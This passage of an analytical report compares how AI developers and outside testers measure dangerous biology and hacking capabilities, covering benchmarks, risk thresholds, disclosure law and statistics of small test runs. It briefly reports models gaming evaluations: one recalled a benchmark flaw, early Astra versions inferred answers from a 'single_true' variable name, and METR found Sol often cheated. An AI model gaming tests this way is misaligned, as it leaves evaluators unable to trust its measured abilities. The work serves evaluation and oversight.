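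These counts are better evidence of the industry's habits in 2025 than of any company's openness now. The companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, and McCaslin helped write both the standard and the audit. The counts also give every criterion equal weight, although a missing token limit makes comparison harder than a missing forecast of future performance does.

The virology test shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. In the o3 report, OpenAI asked models to choose one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio later used its harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so readers had little reason to suspect that the easier format could no longer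 distinguish the models. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

Reed and colleagues have the same problem when they add human scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the model beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. But on the virology test, as they note, the human score comes from the harder format and Gemini's from the easier one, so that comparison favours Gemini.

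### Which result would have triggered the threshold

Without a published trigger, readers can't tell how close a model came to a threshold. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared eight companies' safety frameworks with the EU Code of Practice. It found no clear mapping from OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds to particular test results, and no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The table combines its findings on Meta and xAI with evidence from reports on the other three companies' models.

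| Company | Published trigger | Source of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: indicative scores in biology, none for Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI on Astra |
| Anthropic | Unclear for CB-2 | thezvi on Mythos 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Absent for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reed and colleagues |
| Meta | Absent: threat scenarios instead of scores | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Stated: numerical limits | Future of Life Institute |

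The mark for Anthropic concerns an exercise in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but objects that the company should state what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, readers can see that the new model did better, but not how far below the threshold it remains or whether 30 days, for example, would have been enough to cross it.

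xAI's triggers are the clearest in the table, yet they reveal the least about dangerous ability. Besides its limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, the company requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. xAI tied neither limit to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. A precise trigger helps a comparison only if it measures the capability in question.

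### A larger audit of published scores

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines reporting on a much larger scale, though mostly for general benchmarks. It combines about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its tool adds four signals to these results, including one for comparability. When at least two reports cover the same model, benchmark and scoring rule, this signal flags scores that differ by more than 5 percent and lists the settings that differ.

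The tool can seldom make such a check, because 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs have scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The settings that might explain the differences are usually not reported. Reuel and colleagues found no reported limit on output tokens for 95.6 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, the kind most relevant to cyberattacks, they found no case that reported either the evaluation plan or its limits.

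Where a developer and an outside party had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outside parties' entries contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, while the developers' entries contained none. The zero probably exaggerates the difference, because the tool relies on what other databases have collected, and OpenAI, for example, publishes some settings in its system cards.

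The comparability signal can also indicate disagreement when results differ only by chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 percentage points over 40 percent of the time. With 10,000 questions, that would almost never happen. A fixed threshold therefore works for large question sets but not for many cyber tests, which may contain only a few dozen tasks.

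### Reasons for withholding details

Developers withhold some details that could help attackers. OpenAI doesn't name the products Astra broke into or explain how its exploits work, because the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. Meta doesn't publish how someone could carry out its threat scenarios. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

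Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Astra, for example, used a flaw it remembered to complete an ExploitBench task. Models can also exploit much smaller clues. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, early versions of Astra saw a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment and worked out that each problem had a single right answer.

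These are good reasons to keep exploits and most questions secret, but they don't justify most of the gaps in the tables above. Publishing a token limit, the number of attempts or the rule for refusals wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or give a future model the answers. A company might have a commercial reason to hide its testing budget, or might not want to reveal that it tested lightly, but neither is a safety reason. Even when the questions are secret, Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with any dangerous parts removed. Anthropic's Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or planning.

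A developer can let a trusted third party inspect details that must stay secret. STREAM counts a withheld item as reported if the developer gives a security reason and a third party confirms the item's contents. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports name each outside evaluator and link to its assessment of the exact version tested. It also proposes that developers provide a clear way to challenge a claim and set deadlines for answering.

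This arrangement works better for checking one company's test than for comparing two. If one institute confirms that OpenAI tested thoroughly, and another confirms the same of Anthropic, readers still don't know whether the two tests were equally thorough. To establish that, the same institute would have to see both companies' details and publish a joint finding, such as that both allowed at least 50 million tokens and removed refusals. Such a finding would reveal no questions or exploits. Reed and colleagues also note that outside testers sometimes work under severe time limits before a release, which is a reason to publish whatever is safe so that more people can check for mistakes.

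### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

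The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or which test conditions it must report. A company could apparently comply by summarising a biology test and its result without giving the token limit or the number of attempts. The duty to explain removals applies only to material that was originally in the report, so it does little about conditions the company never included.

The EU Code of Practice requires more of its signatories, but most of what they disclose stays private. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, signatories must justify their risk thresholds and add safety margins for uncertainty. They send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples give the AI Office the example questions that Reed and colleagues found in none of the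 three public reports. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. They may remove sensitive material from it.

Signatories can still choose different tests, so even the full reports may not be directly comparable. But the AI Office, unlike the public, can ask two companies for the same missing details. It has less information about Meta, which declined to sign the Code in July 2025, though the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk whether or not they signed.

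## Benchmarks that several developers report

Developers choose their own tests, but a few benchmarks appear in results for more than one company's models. These allow a more direct comparison than the verdicts do, because every model can be tested on the same questions with the same scoring rule. The main ones in biology are the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench. In cybersecurity they are Cybench, CyberGym and, more recently, ExploitBench.

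### What each test asks of a model

The VCT consists of 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio, which created the test, says it leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing hardly helps, since a question with six statements allows 64 different selections.

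This rule also makes scores look low. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent in April 2026. If every question had six statements and the test-taker judged each one independently, those scores would mean that the experts judged about 78 percent of the statements correctly and GPT-5.5 about 90 percent.

ProtocolQA describes a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, gives the bad result that followed, and asks how to fix the procedure.

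Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built target to find a hidden piece of text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CyberGym* that such idealised exercises often miss the complications of real software. Their benchmark uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, an AI agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input succeeds if it sets off an error detector in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. Security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

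Triggering a flaw is only an early stage of an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets through 16 steps. These start with reaching the faulty code, progress through crashing the program and reading protected memory, and end with running code of the attacker's choice. The model receives the patch that fixed the flaw, but no working example of an attack. All 41 flaws are in V8, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each, which gives some idea of how hard they are to exploit.

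| Test | Recent results | Human comparison | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra 55.8%; Gemini 3.1 Pro below 52%; Claude Opus 4.6 about 42% | Expert average of 22.1% | No, but the best models beat every expert tested |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | GPT-6 Astra 41.4% | 54% for a strong expert | Not yet |
| CyberGym | In 2025, GPT-5 22.0% on 300 tasks; Claude Sonnet 4 17.9% on all 1,507 | About five hours per flaw | Not in 2025 |
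| ExploitBench | Attacker's code run on 41 of 41 flaws by GPT-6 Astra, 18 by Claude Mythos Preview, 1 by GPT-5.5 | $10,000 reward per flaw | Yes, for Astra |

The CyberGym scores are out of date. The VCT results can't show how Astra compares with Anthropic's best current model, because Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026 and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The Claude Opus 4.6 score is also an approximate figure, taken from Anterola and colleagues.

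Astra's lead over Mythos Preview on ExploitBench is large enough to suggest that Astra is better at exploiting known V8 flaws, even allowing for flaws it may have remembered. But Mythos Preview is an older model, so the result is a poor guide to Anthropic's current models.

Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the best models. OpenAI has retired two other cyber tests as saturated: its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications. Lee and Brumley cite an earlier finding that the best agents could exploit at most 13 percent of the flaws in CVE-Bench. OpenAI's public cyber benchmarks for Astra don't include Cybench or CyberGym, so readers can't use either test to compare Astra with another company's model.

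### One name, several tests

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions to require written answers. A model that knows 41 percent of the answers and guesses the rest would score 41 percent on the open-ended version. With four options per question, it would score about 56 percent, because a quarter of its guesses would be right (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.25). Seeing the correct answer among the options might raise the score further. So one developer's multiple-choice score of 56 percent could reflect the same knowledge as another's open-ended score of 41 percent.

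Testers also sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Models that can't process images can answer only the text questions in the VCT, and SecureBio charts results on that subset separately. Comparing a score on the subset with one on the full test requires knowing whether the text questions are easier than the others.

Refusals can mean that each model is scored on a different set of questions. SecureBio excludes the questions a model refuses, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered, but those may have been the easiest.

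Astra has three scores even on the full VCT. OpenAI's run gave 55.78 percent, or 63.11 percent with refusals counted as successes, while SecureBio's run gave 57.8 percent with refused questions excluded. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's run would give about 60 percent (55.78 / 92.67), so the treatment of refusals doesn't explain the whole difference. The two testers may have used different versions of the model or different set-ups. All three scores are higher than GPT-5.5's 52.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than GPT-5.5, so Astra leads Gemini 3.1 Pro whichever score is used.

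SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model a VCT score of about 54 percent "without the Codex harness", OpenAI's software for running coding agents. The harness matters when comparing developers' scores because another developer's model would normally run in different software.

New versions and similar names cause further confusion. ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, had 898 tasks when Lee and Brumley described it, but OpenAI gave Astra a version with 869. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a separate test from CyberGym, with its own scores. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, which agents must find, trigger and repair.

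#### Two CyberGym scores

The best results in Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments were 17.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0 percent for GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored a reported 81.8 percent in OpenAI's own harness. Models very probably improved at this kind of hacking over that year, but the 2025 experiments show how much the set-up can change a score, so the difference doesn't establish that they became about four times as good.

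On CyberGym, GPT-5 scored 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. Giving a model more information also raised scores. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws when it had only the source code and about 9.4 percent when it also had the usual description. It did much better on two easier levels, one that adds details of the crash and one that also adds the patch.

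GPT-4.1 solved different tasks depending on the agent software it used. Its success rate was similar with each of four agents, but together the four solved 18.4 percent of the tasks, nearly twice the best single result. Another model, o4-mini, solved only about 2.5 percent, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation. Agent software that answered these requests automatically might have raised its score without any change in the model.

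Newer models may also remember more of the flaws from training. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of this in 2025, but their test could easily have missed it. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7 percent of the flaws that became public before its knowledge cutoff and 5.6 percent of the later ones, or only eight successes in the later group. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, every flaw in the benchmark had been public for at least a year.

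To compare 81.8 percent with the older scores, a reader would need to know which tasks OpenAI ran, what information the model received and what the harness did. Running GPT-5.5 in the 2025 setup, or GPT-5 in OpenAI's, would separate progress in the model from progress in the software around it.

### Linking different tests

When two models have not taken the same test, statistics can sometimes link them through other models that took both tests. The method gives each model an ability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and assumes that scores follow a logistic curve:

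score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases.

Suppose test B is one unit harder than test A, and both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73 percent on A, which puts its ability one unit above A's difficulty, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. Model Y scores 50 percent on B, so its ability equals B's difficulty, which is also one unit above A's. The two models are equally able, although their scores differ by 23 points.

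The difference in difficulty has to be estimated from models that took both tests. With a slope of 1, the formula can be rearranged as *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. A third model that scored 88 percent on A and 73 percent on B would be two units above A's difficulty and one unit above B's, so B would be one unit harder. The comparison also depends on the slope. If test A had a slope of 2 and the difficulties stayed the same, X's 73 percent would put it only half a unit above A's difficulty, and Y would be the more able model.

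The formula also shows why a saturated test is a poor link. On a test of 40 tasks with a slope of 1, going from 20 successes to 21 raises the ability estimate by 0.1 units. Going from 38 to 39 raises it by 0.7 units, so a single lucky success can change the result considerably. A perfect score, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, gives no finite estimate, because it shows only that the model's ability is beyond the range of the test.

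### Epoch's index and its assumptions

This method is mainly used to measure general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than one in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the formula connected the models and benchmarks in the other pairs. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the paper gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, ability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.26 for Claude Opus 4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

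On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units per year. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is roughly four months of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates with new results and expresses in different units. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, but the code is public.

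The method depends on enough models having taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. That condition is easy to meet in mathematics and coding but much harder for dangerous capabilities, where developers rely on private tests and drop public ones once they become saturated. The formula also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, hard tests, because few models do well on them at first.

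The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. On average, it explained 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, so the assumption is a fair approximation. But it has systematic exceptions. Some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. These differences between developers matter when comparing how dangerous their models are, because coding skill is probably more useful than vision in a cyberattack.

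Finally, the method treats scores as if they came from similar test conditions, but much of Epoch's data comes from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Even a shared time limit may not make conditions equal. Lee and Brumley, who limit turns instead of time, report that some models took about eight times as many turns as others under a two-hour limit on ExploitGym.

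### Whether general ability predicts dangerous ability

If a general index predicted dangerous ability, readers could rank models using ordinary benchmark scores, which are plentiful. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon for software tasks, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. The index may also help predict cyberattack ability, which draws on similar skills, but attacking a defended system is different from completing ordinary software tasks.

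Comparing the index with VCT scores provides a rough check in biology. The scores for o1 and o3 come from SecureBio, and the other two are approximations from Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | General ability | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | About 35% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 35% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | About 41% |

The two models with higher general ability did better in virology than the other two, but GPT-5 scores higher than o3 on the index and lower on the VCT. Four models are too few to establish whether virology performance tracks general ability, especially as the two measurements may have used different reasoning settings.

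CyberGym is a clearer exception. Wang and colleagues tested three models specialised for software engineering, which had done well on SWE-bench, and none solved more than 2.0 percent of the CyberGym tasks. Judging these models by their coding scores would have meant overestimating their hacking ability.

Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also show that dangerous abilities don't all improve together. Astra broke into far more software than Sol did in OpenAI's internal test, but it was no better at predicting how well virus shells package genetic material. On a SecureBio test of rare biological knowledge, Astra scored 61.6 percent, down from Sol's 67.6 percent, although differences in which questions each model refused may explain some of the decline. A single ability number can't predict both a large improvement on one test and a decline on another.

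Even an accurate general index might give little warning of a jump in a dangerous capability. If a test of that capability has a slope of 4, a rise of 0.75 units in ability takes the score from about 5 percent to 50 percent. ExploitBench may have a similarly steep slope. Together, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested exploited only one flaw to run an attacker's code, while Mythos Preview exploited 18. Someone watching a general index rise steadily could not tell where such a jump would come without results from the dangerous capability test. A general index is therefore useful for deciding which models to test, but it can't replace the tests.

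### From a benchmark score to a threshold

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every expert who took the VCT. But OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a novice could make a known biological threat with the model's help. A novice would have to know what to ask, obtain the materials and carry out delicate laboratory work, none of which the VCT measures. A rise in score from 52 to 58 percent adds little danger if novices mostly fail because they can't get hold of a pathogen, but it could matter a great deal if they fail because they can't work out why their cultures keep dying.

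Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and assign the VCT to the stage of enhancing a pathogen. The later stages of preparing the agent as a weapon and spreading it have no agreed AI test. Their proposed common minimum threshold therefore requires expert-level performance on the VCT, which models have already reached, but that performance alone doesn't trigger it.

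The gap is just as wide in cybersecurity. CyberGym counts a crash as a success, but a crash doesn't give an attacker control. GPT-5.5 has a reported score of 81.8 percent on CyberGym, but it exploited only one of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run an attacker's code, and only when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. Part of the difference comes from the targets, because V8, which ExploitBench uses, is unusually well defended. Still, reading the CyberGym score as a rate of successful attacks would greatly overestimate the model. ExploitBench is closer to a real attack, but it gives the model each flaw's location, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find flaws itself, which one route to OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

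A benchmark can still rank models correctly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 real software projects for unknown flaws. They confirmed seven discoveries by GPT-4.1 and 22 by GPT-5, which had also done better on CyberGym. A comparison of two models is limited evidence, but it suggests that CyberGym measures a skill that is useful outside the test.

A benchmark can rank models, but it doesn't supply the cut-off that a threshold also requires. The 31 percent mark OpenAI uses on the VCT, for example, is roughly the score of a virologist who does better than four-fifths of their peers, not the score at which a model's help would start to let novices produce a dangerous virus.

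## Independent tests of many developers' models

An outside tester can give models from different developers the same tools, token budget and rule for refusals, which makes differences in scores much more likely to come from the models. The tester also publishes scores rather than risk designations, so each company's rule for doubtful cases doesn't affect the comparison.

An independent test can rank models correctly without drawing out their full abilities. Suppose models A and B would succeed 60 and 40 percent of the time in ideal conditions, and the tester's simple scaffold halves both rates. A still leads, 30 percent to 20. But if the scaffold halved only A's rate, B would lead, 40 percent to 30. A uniform protocol is therefore fair only if it suits the models about equally well.

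An outside tester can also choose benchmarks without a stake in the result. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used tests it had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished, and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's scores may well have been accurate, since CAISI reproduced the one it checked. The results differ mainly because the model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out.

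### The testers and their access

Four organisations have published results for models from several developers:

| Tester | What it measures | Developers covered | Example of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK government) | Short hacking tasks and cyber ranges | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with cyber safeguards off |
| CAISI (US government) | Hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, run on cloud computers |
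| METR (nonprofit) | Length of software tasks | OpenAI, Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol in two versions, with its raw reasoning |
| SecureBio (nonprofit) | Practical biology, and refusals of dangerous requests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | GPT-5.6 Sol before release, without some safeguards |

AISI's short tasks range from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that require ten or more years of experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

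CAISI's main hacking test has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran every model with the same agent software and a budget of one million tokens, weighted by type. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 32 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's figure from a subset. With 285 challenges, a gap of more than about 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so GPT-5.5's 25-point lead over Opus 4.6 is real on this test at this budget. That lead doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, because the comparison didn't include Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

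CAISI also combines its test results into a single score for each model, using a simpler version of the method behind Epoch's index, with the same slope for every task. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, has roughly four times the odds of Opus 4.6, which scored 999. But hacking accounts for only a fifth of the score, so the score mostly reflects general ability.

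METR's time horizons measure software work rather than attacks. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the two versions of the model, a guide to OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers can't know what METR would have published otherwise. The approved post reports that Sol often cheated, so OpenAI did not block everything unflattering.

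In biology, SecureBio's virology test gives the best comparison across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SecureBio also measures safeguards separately from ability, which the companies' scales don't do. Before Sol's release, SecureBio tested it without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around the model. Sol's answers occasionally contained hazardous information, such as how different mutations might affect a virus's pandemic potential. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk prompts. The best systems on BioTIER refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts.

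### One simulated network, many models

AISI has run models from several developers on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and must exploit a chain of weaknesses, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens. AISI deliberately built the attack route into the network, included no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

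| Model | Completed runs | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 11 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and developers may keep training the model after an outside tester receives one. The result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test in which the American models ran with their safeguards disabled.

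The average number of steps completed shows differences that the count of completed runs misses. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both failed every time, but Opus got five steps further on average. Kimi K3 completed a run and Opus did not, yet their averages are almost the same, so the one success is poor evidence that Kimi is the better attacker. But some steps are harder than others, and a model can fail at a difficult step that has little to do with the rest. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test did not show what it could do with the equipment.

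Uniform tests also cover models that have no label. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in late 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for both companies' models and the leading American ones on the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

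OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. This evidence suggests that GLM-5.2, which had no risk label, had similar hacking skills. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. It did less well in longer attacks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on that comparison because it has few ranges.

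### GPT-5.5 against Claude Mythos Preview

The Last Ones is also the clearest test of whether labels from different companies track ability, because only one of the two models that did best on it in spring 2026 had a cyber level. OpenAI stated in August that it had assessed its models before Astra at High rather than Critical, which would include GPT-5.5. The other model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had no cyber level because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In the model's system card, Anthropic put its cyber tests in a separate section from the tests for its weapons and AI research thresholds.

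Anthropic's conduct suggested that Mythos Preview was more dangerous at hacking than GPT-5.5, though the risk labels alone might have suggested the opposite. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and, according to Epoch AI, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

In AISI's later results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.37 (two-sided *p*, Fisher's exact test). If GPT-5.5 had completed two runs instead of three, *p* would be about 0.17.

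Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if *p* is below 0.05, and neither figure is close to that. GPT-5.5 had three successes, so Mythos Preview would have needed nine for the difference to be significant.

#### What ten runs can settle

A test this small would usually miss even a large difference. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 60 percent and GPT-5.5's were 30 percent, ten runs of each would give a statistically significant result only about 12 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each model. The extra runs might not be expensive. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 at Anthropic's advertised price, so 40 more at that price would cost about $3,400, though Mythos Preview may cost more per token.

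More runs on the same network would measure success only on that network. A model might be good at one technique that The Last Ones requires, and a different network might reverse the models' ranking.

A *p* of 0.37 doesn't mean that the models are equal. Suppose that before the test every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely for each model. After these results, there is about a 90 percent chance that Mythos Preview has the higher rate on this network, and about a 1 percent chance that its rate is at least 20 points lower than GPT-5.5's.

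Ten runs are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, but they make it very unlikely that the model, which had no cyber level, was much worse than the one rated High. Mythos Preview had no level because of how Anthropic had written its policy, so the missing level was not evidence about its hacking ability.

The comparison also depended on which checkpoint AISI tested. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs, the same number as GPT-5.5, and the later one completed six. That rise could be luck, since it is the same size as the gap between the later checkpoint and GPT-5.5. But the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, which no model had done before.

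AISI's short tasks don't separate the two models either. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. On ExploitBench, which tests a narrower skill, Mythos Preview had 18 successful attacks to GPT-5.5's one, a lead far too large to be chance. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better at writing difficult exploits, but any lead in attacking a weakly defended network from start to finish remains unproven.

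Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it is weaker evidence that either model was harmless, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and criminals may take months to learn to use a new tool effectively.

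### A harder network and the Critical label

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, AISI reports results from Zero Energy, a range with much better defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

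The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, and it has separate systems for ordinary business, administrators and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on each computer looks for attacks. The model starts on a machine that can access the network, but it has no network account. It must recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

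| Model | OpenAI's cyber level | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

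Here the labels match the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as High, and Sol failed every time. Both models labeled Critical succeeded in every completed run. Even if AISI had given Sol only three attempts, a split this complete between Sol and GPT-6 Astra would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

A second tester, Irregular, found the same order. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and Sol solved 34. So OpenAI's step from High to Critical corresponded to a large increase in ability. The labels are less informative within a level. OpenAI treats Sol, which it presents as the flagship, as High in cybersecurity, along with the cheaper Terra and the still cheaper Luna.

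AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy quite closely resembles one of OpenAI's routes to Critical, a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The Astra models, told only the objective, formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its rating three months before the results came out, so the results are a check on that judgement and not part of the original case for it.

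The target may not have been hardened enough. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reservations in AISI's technical report. No person or AI system was responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords in memory, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

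AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the task easier than AISI intended. The error probably doesn't explain why Astra did better than Sol, as long as the same flaw was present when Sol was tested.

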